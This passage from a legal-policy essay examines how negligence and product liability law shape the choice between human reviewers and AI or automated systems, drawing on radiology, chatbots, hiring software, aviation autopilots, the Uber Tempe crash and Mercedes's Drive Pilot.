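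There is little evidence that this process has started. Froomkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the removal of humans from radiology had already begun, but their example was one university's cancelled course for radiology technicians, not radiologists. American hospitals have since offered a record number of training places for radiologists. This doesn't refute their prediction, which is about software that is clearly better than doctors, but for the prediction to come true, the FDA would also have to let more software work alone. Froomkin and colleagues also concede that cheap, accurate software would tend to displace doctors even without any push from malpractice law.

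### Requiring a doctor who really reviews

Froomkin and colleagues want to change the standard of care before this happens. They considered taxing diagnostic software to pay for a small corps of expert radiologists who would check its accuracy. They also considered shielding from liability any doctor who overrides the software, unless the decision was grossly negligent. That would remove doctors' fear of disagreeing with the software, but they worried that doctors would then override too many correct diagnoses.

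They settled on a standard of care that requires both the software and meaningful review by a doctor. A clinic that used the software alone would fall below the standard, however accurate the software was. A doctor who overrode the software would have to defend the decision on the facts, as doctors do now, but a court would not treat the override as negligent in itself.

In the invented example, this rule would increase the radiologist's legal risk from following the software without thinking. If she were fully liable for wrongly following the software or wrongly overriding it, she would override it whenever she was more than 50% sure it was wrong, which is also best for the patient.

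Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is expensive. The clinic pays for both the machine and the doctor, and some patients may be unable to afford the resulting care. The word "meaningful" is also vague. Froomkin and colleagues would leave courts to define it case by case, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how closely courts examine the doctor's role. A clinic that can satisfy a court with a $2 signature has no legal reason to pay for a $20 review, so a lax version of the rule would keep the doctor employed without ensuring that the doctor exercises judgment.

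It might not preserve the training data either. The software learns only from correct overrides, and a doctor will find fewer of its mistakes as it improves. Froomkin and colleagues accept that nobody can know in advance whether there would be enough correct overrides.

### Whether better software creates a duty

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, rejects the first step of the argument, at least for English law. She argues that a doctor is not obliged to use or follow software just because it has a better average record.

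Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), English courts do not find a doctor negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. An English radiologist who trusts her own reading over the software's is therefore fairly safe from liability if respected colleagues would do the same and can give good reasons.

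Berz resists a duty mainly because software that outperforms doctors overall can still do worse for people with rare conditions, or for ethnic minorities who seldom appear in its training data. The doctor often can't tell whether the patient belongs to such a group, because the software doesn't explain its answer. Berz cites a 2025 study in which machine-learning models for hospital use missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

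She also argues that the software must be better than the particular doctor, not just the average one. This argument is less convincing because, as she explains earlier in the article, English law holds doctors to an objective standard so that courts need not adjust it to each defendant's experience. An excellent doctor's record might still help show that following the software would not have saved the patient, but that concerns causation, not duty.

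Berz does accept that a duty can arise. Regulators must have approved the software, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed it. Doctors must also have enough information about the software's limits and be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it produced a given result. Then a doctor who ignores the software must explain why, and unease alone is not enough. She adds that professional custom may eventually replace formal endorsement.

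Berz therefore disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues partly about how soon the duty arises and who decides that the software is good enough, but more about the doctor's role afterwards. She argues that a clinician must always be able to justify the decision in terms other people can understand, and that blind reliance on the software can itself be negligent. A hospital that removed the doctor would have nobody to give that justification. But her framework is a proposal for how judges should apply existing cases, and a court might give more weight than she does to a large gap in accuracy.

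She also cites a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. As long as that remains true, a doctor who reviews scans independently still improves safety, and a hospital that pays for its errors has some reason to keep that doctor. Froomkin and colleagues expect such an advantage at first but think it will fade as the software improves.

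### Judging people by the machine's standard

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, wants tort law to encourage automation wherever machines are safer. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he argues that current law discourages it, because people usually pay only for injuries they cause through carelessness, while the supplier of a machine is probably strictly liable for the same injuries.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors who read 10,000 scans harm ten patients, four of them through carelessness, and that software reading the same scans harms six. The doctors' employer pays for four injuries and the software's supplier pays for six. The software is safer but has the larger liability bill, which the supplier will presumably pass on in its price.

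Abbott proposes that a supplier be liable only for negligence if it can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. Abbott also proposes that courts judge negligence by comparing what the machine did, not how its makers designed it, with what a reasonable person would have done. For example, if software made six errors and a competent doctor would have avoided two of them, the supplier would pay for those two.

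Once machines are safer than people and practical to substitute for them, Abbott would have courts judge people by what the machine would have done. If the software would have avoided eight of the doctors' ten errors, their employer would pay for those eight, even where the doctors did their best. Abbott would not force anyone to automate, but people who kept doing the work themselves would risk liability for errors the machine would have avoided.

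In the invented case, the doctors become liable for eight injuries instead of four, and the software's supplier for two instead of six. That would be a strong reason to remove the doctors. It would also leave four of the six patients whom the software harmed without compensation from its supplier. Abbott mostly compares a person with a machine, but hospitals often use the two together. A reviewing doctor who wrongly overrode the software would fail Abbott's second test almost automatically, so the test would make honest disagreement with the software even riskier.

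Abbott's complaint about current law fits the European Union under its new directive better than it fits the United States, where software suppliers may not face strict liability at all. Even where strict liability applies, it need not stop automation. Carmakers, for example, have volunteered to pay for crashes that their systems cause.

### Wrongs without a wrongdoer

Diamantis's argument applies even if software is no better than people. A company has no mind, so when a legal claim requires knowledge or intent, courts look for an employee who had it and attribute it to the company through *respondeat superior*. If software made the decision, there may be no such employee. Software is not legally an employee and has no mental state to attribute to the company.

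In a 2019 post on a University of Oxford law blog, Diamantis gave three examples. A lender's program approves mortgages in a racially discriminatory pattern, a bank's program trades on confidential information, and rival shops' pricing programs settle on the same inflated price. If employees had done these things, a court could ask what they knew or agreed. A court can't take that inquiry far with software, even if the company's behaviour looks the same from outside. He predicted that companies would therefore automate before anyone had tested the software properly.

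Three years later, in the abstract of *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) states that some corporations have discovered the loophole and "are rapidly automating business functions to limit their own liability risk". The abstract names none of these corporations. It lists harms that corporate software has caused, including discrimination against loan applicants and traffic deaths, but these harms don't show why the companies adopted the software. A bank that replaces its loan officers with software also saves their salaries. To separate the two motives, a researcher would need internal documents, or figures showing that firms automate faster where a legal claim requires proof of intent than where it doesn't. Without such evidence, Diamantis's statement is better read as a prediction about incentives than as a finding about what firms do.

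Diamantis proposes that courts treat software as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for the software's conduct as it is for a clerk's. Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, objects that software is an extension of the company's plans, while a rogue employee can depart from them. She would attribute the software's conduct to the company directly. Either approach would remove most of the liability advantage of replacing a person with software.

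### Intent and carelessness

The loophole is widest for wrongs that require knowledge or purpose. Fraud is the clearest example in tort law, since the victim must usually show that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Insider trading and price-fixing, mainly statutory wrongs, raise the same difficulty. But as Diamantis says, a company is still liable in the ordinary way if an employee deliberately designs a program to break the law.

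Intent can also affect the size of an award. In California, punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, require malice, oppression or fraud. A plaintiff seeking them from a corporation must generally tie that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. A program's mistake doesn't meet that test, but a manager's decision to keep using a program he knew was dangerous might.

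Most accidents give rise to negligence claims, which don't require intent to harm. A patient can sue a clinic for buying untested software, ignoring reports of its errors, or removing the doctor too soon. People at the clinic made those decisions, even if nobody looked at the patient's scan. A product liability claim against the software's maker doesn't require proof that an employee was careless, at least where courts apply strict liability.

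Removing the human may still make carelessness harder to prove. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes the death of Wanda Holbrook at a car plant in 2015. An assembly robot bypassed its safety protocols, entered an area it was not supposed to enter and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He couldn't simply say that one of them had killed her, so he had to find an earlier careless act that had led to her death. More than five years later, he was still in court. The case is an imperfect test of the argument because American workers' compensation laws generally stop families from suing an employer for negligence, which would have narrowed his choice of defendants after an accident with any machine.

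Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks ordinary liability rules can work if courts make it easier to work out who was at fault. His title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without carelessness. Berz doubts the doctrine will help much with diagnostic software. Even a well-tested program sometimes misses a tumour, so a miss alone is not a sign of carelessness. The developer, the hospital and the doctor also each control only part of the system.

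She puts more hope in records. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out legally required noise tests, so the English Court of Appeal judged the claimant's evidence more favourably. Courts might do the same when a clinic has kept no record of its software's outputs. If they did, a company would gain less from having nobody who could be questioned about the decision.

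### A statute, a chatbot and a hiring program

California has blocked one way for defendants to escape liability. Since 1 January 2026, a section of its Civil Code has stopped them from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The section comes from a bill whose final text the state assembly approved by 78 votes to 0, and which became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the section "narrow but targeted".

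The bill makes little difference to Diamantis's strongest cases because it removes a defence without reducing what plaintiffs must prove. Someone suing for fraud must still find a person at the company who had the necessary knowledge. In a negligence case, the company may still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the software's error or that the error didn't cause the injury.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline made an argument close to the one California has now banned. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information the chatbot had provided. The tribunal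 took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the case is a weak precedent. Its reasoning still counts against the view that liability rewards automation, since the airline would have owed much the same if a clerk had given the wrong answer. But Moffatt only had to show carelessness. To prove fraud, he would have had to show that someone at Air Canada knew the chatbot's answer was false.

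*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in northern California, shows the same division within a single lawsuit. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that employers turned him down every time because the software discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

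In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case go ahead. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated to its software the job of rejecting candidates, which their own staff used to do. She refused to distinguish between human and software decision-makers, warning that doing so could gut anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software actually discriminates.

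The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended its software to discriminate. This is the gap Diamantis describes, although plaintiffs often struggle to prove intent against human recruiters too.

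The gap matters less in hiring than in fraud because American employment law lets people sue without proving intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this rule, known as disparate-impact liability. His order does not stop private suits such as Mobley's, but if Congress or the Supreme Court ended those, an employer could lower its legal risk by replacing a biased recruiter with equally biased software.

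## The view that liability keeps a human mainly to take the blame

The invented clinic in the first section could buy a $2 signature from an outside professional who prevented no errors but bore 80% of the liability. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave a name to people in roughly that position. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects the machine's reputation by taking the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent.

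Elish writes that a human operator can end up taking the blame "accidentally or intentionally". It is accidental when engineers automate everything except emergencies and reporters then look first at whoever was at the controls. A firm does it intentionally if it keeps a person there because blame will fall on them. Only the intentional kind is a staffing decision made with liability in mind, and Elish's main historical cases are closer to the accidental kind. She also says she is studying how Americans perceive blame, not who is legally liable, so her cases do not show who paid.

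### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Alarms were going off all over the control room, and no instrument directly measured the water level in the reactor. The operators had to infer it from a connected tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and overrode emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

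The operators made the accident much worse, but they were acting on misleading instruments. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The president's commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. The operators took much of the blame, but the plant's insurers paid for a $25 million settlement with local people and businesses in 1981.

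The crew of Air France Flight 447 had a better chance of preventing disaster. Their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009 when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a speed reading, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer dropped its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the plane up. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up. Every pilot learns to push the nose down in a stall, and more than a minute later the plane was still high enough to recover easily. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

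The cockpit's design made the remedy harder to find. One pilot could push his stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots mostly monitor the automation. Airbus already knew that the speed sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

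French investigators listed the sensors, the cockpit's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports led with the pilots. That coverage may have helped Airbus, which built the plane, but it did not help Air France's legal position. Under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, an airline owes compensation to the families of passengers killed on board and cannot use its own pilots' mistakes as a defence.

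Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. In six known accidents it delivered massive overdoses while its screen indicated that no dose had gone out. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents took months of inquiry to come to light, and partly because the technicians could not see that anything was wrong. On that reasoning, a person makes a convincing culprit only if they seem to have been able to intervene, so a firm that wanted someone to blame would have to give that person at least a stop button.

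### Lawsuits over autopilots

Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced how American courts have dealt with autopilots since the 1950s. Courts mostly didn't shift responsibility for crashes to the autopilots' designers, even though newspapers had been describing autopilots as replacements for the crew. A federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Elish and Hwang found that courts hold the pilot responsible under this rule, and usually the airline by extension, whether the pilot misused the autopilot, left it off or acted on its faulty information.

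In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet. The claimant blamed air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot for not switching on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1962), the claimant argued that the crew had unknowingly knocked an unguarded switch and turned the autopilot off. The autopilot's maker, Bendix, won because its manual had warned that this could happen, so what looked like a design problem was treated as the crew's mistake.

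Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that claimants very rarely win against autopilot makers. Makers can lose if there is good evidence of a malfunction, as in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, but a crash usually destroys such evidence.

This history supports the blame view much more strongly for the companies that make autopilots than for the airlines, which employ the pilots and pay for their mistakes. An airline may also have to pay when no pilot was careless. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a malfunctioning autopilot threw a plane into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger. A California appeals court overturned a verdict for the airline, because the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Since the law requires airlines to carry pilots, their presence is weak evidence of what an airline would choose in order to reduce its liability.

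### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez as its safety driver. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, log unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She supervised the car, which did not need her approval to act.

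The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
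| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Is still looking down |
| 1.0 | Is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was crossing. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. It relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode, partly because the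 two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had more power to prevent the death than Elish's definition suggests. A streaming company's records showed that her account played a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

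The NTSB also severely criticized Uber. Its testing division had no dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. Uber's few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in under a year, so it had reason to expect the problem. It had done little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

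The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), the board's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The NTSB does not decide who is liable, and federal law bars claimants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

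Prosecutors treated the driver and the company differently. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no reasons, and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

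Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* reports that her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played on a different phone, and that Uber should share the blame. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was a felony that the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

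Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019), but the terms are not public. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, contrasts that settlement with the criminal charge and calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" who absolved the failures of the design. That fairly describes the criminal case, but Uber still had to settle despite her presence, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing programme there eight days after the crash. Her presence may have spared Uber a prosecution, but that is a guess without Polk's reasons.

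### When someone to blame saves the firm money

Blaming an employee seldom reduces the damages an employer owes, because of vicarious liability. Arizona, for example, generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, but an employer must also pay its employee's share. An employer can sometimes try to recover the money from the employee afterwards, but few employees could pay much of a large award. California's Labor Code even requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur in doing their jobs. If Diamantis is right that claims are harder to prove when no person made the decision, a firm could be worse off with a careless employee in the loop than with no one.

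Outsiders are more useful to a firm as someone to blame, but how useful depends on how much they can pay. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds an outside reviewer 80% at fault and the clinic 20%, but the reviewer has only $100,000. If each defendant owes only its own share, the clinic pays $200,000 and the patient never receives $700,000 of the award. Some states let the patient collect the whole award from either defendant. In those states, the clinic pays the $900,000 that the reviewer can't, so blaming the reviewer saves it only a tenth of the award. American courts also often hold a hospital liable for an independent doctor if patients reasonably assume the doctor is on its staff.

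A professional with good insurance could pay the full $800,000 but ought to charge for the risk. The signer who charged $2 per scan took on $80 of expected liability each time, so anyone who understood the risk would charge at least $82. A proper review takes $20 of work but halves that liability, so the same person would charge only $60. The clinic's total costs would then be the same as if it bore all the liability itself, and it would buy the proper review. A signature without a proper review is cheap only if the signer underestimates the risk, has too little money to worry about a lawsuit, or can't afford to turn the work down.

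Firms often benefit even more when the human supervising the machine is a customer, because the customer may also be the person it injures. The firm then pays a smaller award instead of having to recover money from someone else, since most American states reduce an injured person's damages by their share of the fault, and a few bar the claim. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that AI companies combine this defence with contract terms that limit their liability, and so make consumers supervise systems they cannot understand. Tesla, for example, has told drivers that they remain responsible while its software steers. However, Robohub's *Why Tesla’s purported liability ‘fix’ is technically and legally questionable* (2015) disputed headlines suggesting that Tesla had solved its liability problem by having drivers trigger each lane change.

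Blaming the operator can also protect sales, because if the public accepts that the operator caused a crash, the maker can keep advertising the machine as reliable. Elish adds that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. In *As the 'pilot error' defense comes to an end*, Geisler, who writes on law for the car industry, describes how carmakers' lawyers have long told juries that the faulty component was "the nut behind the wheel". Geisler thinks this defence is coming to an end.

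But a firm can sometimes blame a human without keeping one in the loop. Google attributed nearly all the crashes involving its test cars between 2015 and 2017 to other drivers. A surprising number were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have been driving in ways that people behind them did not expect. If so, those people were blamed for a problem that the cars had helped to cause, and Google could have blamed them even if its cars had been empty.

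There is little direct evidence that firms keep people mainly to take the blame. Uber's decision to cut its crews from two to one is consistent with this view, because a firm needs only one driver to blame, even if two would be safer. But Uber said it made the change to test more cars, which is enough to explain the decision.

### A person with the power to refuse

Someone who must answer for a decision also has a reason to refuse to make a bad one. The rule that makes a pilot directly responsible for a flight also gives the pilot "final authority" over it and permission to break other flight rules in an emergency. A captain who thinks a plane is unsafe can therefore refuse to take off, and has strong personal reasons to do so. A radiologist who could lose a licence is in a similar position when software misreads a scan. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a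 machine can't answer to society in the same way. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer. Elish and Hwang want the law to hold designers responsible as well, not to excuse every operator.

Whether a reviewer has that kind of authority depends on working conditions that a court or regulator can check, and time is the easiest of these to measure. Under federal guidance, an autopilot must leave the pilot able to recover from a malfunction after a delay of three seconds in cruise, or one second near landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting those figures. Vasquez's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. A doctor who has to sign two hundred scans an hour has 18 seconds for each.

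The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the machine's answer. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked a direct reading of the water level. Htin points out that a hospital may buy software because it finds patterns doctors cannot see, in which case looking at the scan again won't help. Htin recommends that the software show when a case is unlike its training data, and that staff practise on its failures. For some decisions, such as criminal sentencing, the reviewer could record their reasoning before seeing the machine's result.

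The power to stop one decision may not be enough if the danger comes from how the firm set up the system. Vasquez could brake at any time, but she had no control over Uber's decisions to turn off the Volvo's emergency braking and remove the second driver. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and introduced a procedure that let any employee ask it to suspend testing over a safety concern.

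Employees will not use a procedure for overriding a machine if they expect to suffer for it. A reviewer who wrongly stops a machine causes a delay that can be traced to them, whereas nobody sees the accident that a correct stop prevents. Htin describes social workers who use software to assess families. They take the blame for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but they also take the blame if they follow it and it discriminates. A firm that wants real review has to protect people who override the machine for good reasons, even when the machine turns out to have been right.

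A court could also ask how often the reviewer has rejected a decision. Someone who has approved 50,000 decisions without rejecting one may not really be checking them, or the system may make very few errors. A firm can find out which by adding known errors to the queue, much as airport X-ray systems occasionally add false images of weapons to test baggage screeners.

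## Self-driving cars and the carmakers that accept liability

When a car steers itself, the person supervising it is usually the customer. The carmaker pays that person no wage, so its comparison differs from the clinic's. If it keeps a human supervisor, it gives up whatever extra buyers would pay to stop watching the road. It has a reason to let them look away if they would pay a lot for that, even though it will then probably be liable for more crashes. If they would pay little, it might as well leave them in charge.

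### Supervising the car and standing by

SAE International, which sets engineering standards, sorts driving automation into six levels. Nearly all the systems on sale, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, are at Level 2, according to a February 2026 Reuters report in TimesLIVE. A Level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise it constantly, and SAE still considers them to be driving even when their feet are off the pedals. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the system is on, but must take over when prompted.

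Both levels keep a human in the car, but only a Level 2 driver has to check what the machine is doing. A Level 3 driver only needs to be available to take over when needed.

Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. Its *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) explains how the car hands back control. The driver may use the car's screen for work or entertainment but may not sleep or leave the seat, and a camera checks for both. The car prompts the driver to take over if, for example, it loses the lane markings for too long or its microphones pick up an approaching emergency vehicle. It keeps driving while it waits, and can still brake or swerve to avoid a crash. If the driver doesn't respond, it stops with its hazard lights on, calls for help and unlocks the doors. Mercedes designed the system to handle urgent hazards without relying on the driver, whereas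 Uber relied on its test driver to handle emergencies in Tempe.

Drivers have ten seconds to take over. In that time a car travels about 180 metres at 40 mph, and about 360 metres at 81 mph, the top speed Mercedes wants for a later version. The car must either detect a problem that far ahead or handle it without the driver. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that this is a major technical challenge of Level 3.

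German law has let Level 3 drivers take their attention off the road since 2017, but a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, notes that a driver who does so while using only driver assistance can still be negligent.

### What Mercedes agreed to pay for

In March 2022 Mercedes said it would accept legal responsibility for Drive Pilot. According to Thatcham Research's *Mercedes-Benz to accept liability for accidents when Automated Driving System engaged*, Mercedes would be responsible if a fault in its technology directly caused the collision, but not if the driver had "failed to comply with their duty of care". Responsibility would return to a driver who ignored the ten-second warning. IMI's *Why Mercedes-Benz is taking responsibility for its Drive Pilot technology* adds that, according to the company's British arm, the promise applied only in Germany. These terms were narrower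 than one British report, *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*, suggested when it described the promise as covering any crash while the system was engaged.

Mercedes-Benz promises even less in a legal explanation on its website, last updated in May 2024. It says that careless drivers are liable for the accidents they cause, together with the vehicle's holder, that the manufacturer may be liable for damage from a product defect, and that the same rules apply to conventional cars. By that account, Mercedes accepted roughly the liability that German product liability law would have imposed on it anyway. The announcement may still have had some value, because fighting each claim is more embarrassing for a company that has publicly accepted responsibility for its system's faults.

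Under the German *Road Traffic Act*, the holder of a vehicle, usually its owner, is strictly liable to anyone injured by its operation, so injured people don't have to wait for Mercedes to pay. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The Act normally caps this liability at €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the damage. The driver is also liable unless they can show that the damage was not their fault. A person who switches on the automated function still legally counts as the driver.

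CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* explains that holders must also carry liability insurance. Suppose Drive Pilot makes an error in a traffic jam near Stuttgart and hits the car in front while the Mercedes driver is reading emails, as the law allows. The person in the other car can claim from the Mercedes owner's insurer without proving that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from Mercedes, but it must show that the car was defective. If the driver had ignored a request to take over, the insurer would have a weaker case against Mercedes and might bear the whole loss.

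Mercedes's promise therefore mainly affected who ultimately paid. It could reduce insurers' losses, and perhaps their customers' premiums, but it did little for the person in the other car. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, German lawmakers had deliberately kept the driver and owner primarily liable and created no new way to claim directly against the manufacturer.

The promise may have mattered most to people driving Mercedes's cars. The holder's strict liability does not extend to people who were operating the vehicle. Because the law still treats a person using Drive Pilot as the driver, someone it injured would probably fall under that exclusion and would need a claim against the manufacturer.

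Mercedes's promise to accept liability may even be a nuisance in small accidents. Doug Jenkins of the insurer AXA told IMI that an accident management company might just approve a repair costing less than £5,000. Working out whether the lane-keeping software was to blame, and then charging Mercedes, would slow this down.

### Why Mercedes paused Drive Pilot

Drive Pilot worked only on motorways that Mercedes had mapped, with readable lane markings and in good weather, and it could not handle tunnels or toll booths. In the United States it was available only on certain freeways in California and Nevada, in daytime traffic jams, at up to 40 mph. American owners paid $2,500 a year for it. *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* (Jones, 2024) found from state records that 65 cars with the system were for sale in California in April 2024 and that only one had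 sold.

The German version was more useful. The authorities had approved 13,000 km of motorway for Level 3, and in December 2024 they raised the system's maximum speed to 95 km/h, according to Mercedes-Benz (2024). Prices started at €5,950.

In January 2026 Mercedes paused the system and left it out of the updated S-Class, its flagship saloon. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* quotes the spokesman Tobias Mueller as saying that Mercedes did not want to offer a system that didn't benefit customers much, and expected to have a more useful one in two or three years. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state in America was difficult.

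Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a Level 2 system that Mercedes markets as "Level 2++". It can drive through a city, change lanes and navigate in heavy traffic, but the driver must keep watching the road. Mercedes has already sold a version in China. It planned to launch the system in selected German cities by the end of 2026 and in the rest of Germany in early 2027, according to electrive's *New driving assistant from Mercedes available in Germany from late 2026* (2026). Stuttgart and Munich will reportedly get it first.

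The new system does more of the driving than Drive Pilot did, and on harder roads, but Mercedes is probably liable for less of what goes wrong because the driver remains responsible. The new system also needs less equipment. WardsAuto reports that making it a Level 3 system would mainly require full backups for the steering, brakes and power supply. At Level 2, an attentive driver partly serves as the backup, at no cost to Mercedes.

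The switch could have come from worry about liability, or from customers who wanted help in cities and wouldn't pay to look away in a traffic jam. Mercedes didn't cite liability among its reasons, though a company might prefer not to admit that worry. But Mercedes still plans a Level 3 system that works at 81 mph and is testing a driverless S-Class taxi in Abu Dhabi, both of which would leave it with more liability than the slow system it paused. Drive Pilot also had so few American customers that it can't have produced many claims there.

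Low demand and high costs are better explanations. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed the industry and estimated that developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. This is an industry figure, not what Mercedes spent. At $2,500 a year, a company would need to sell 600,000 annual subscriptions to recover $1.5 billion, before paying for sensors or crashes. Mercedes also had trouble with the supply of lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, for Drive Pilot. It ended its deal with the supplier, Luminar, in 2024 because Luminar had not met the contract's requirements, and Luminar later went bankrupt.

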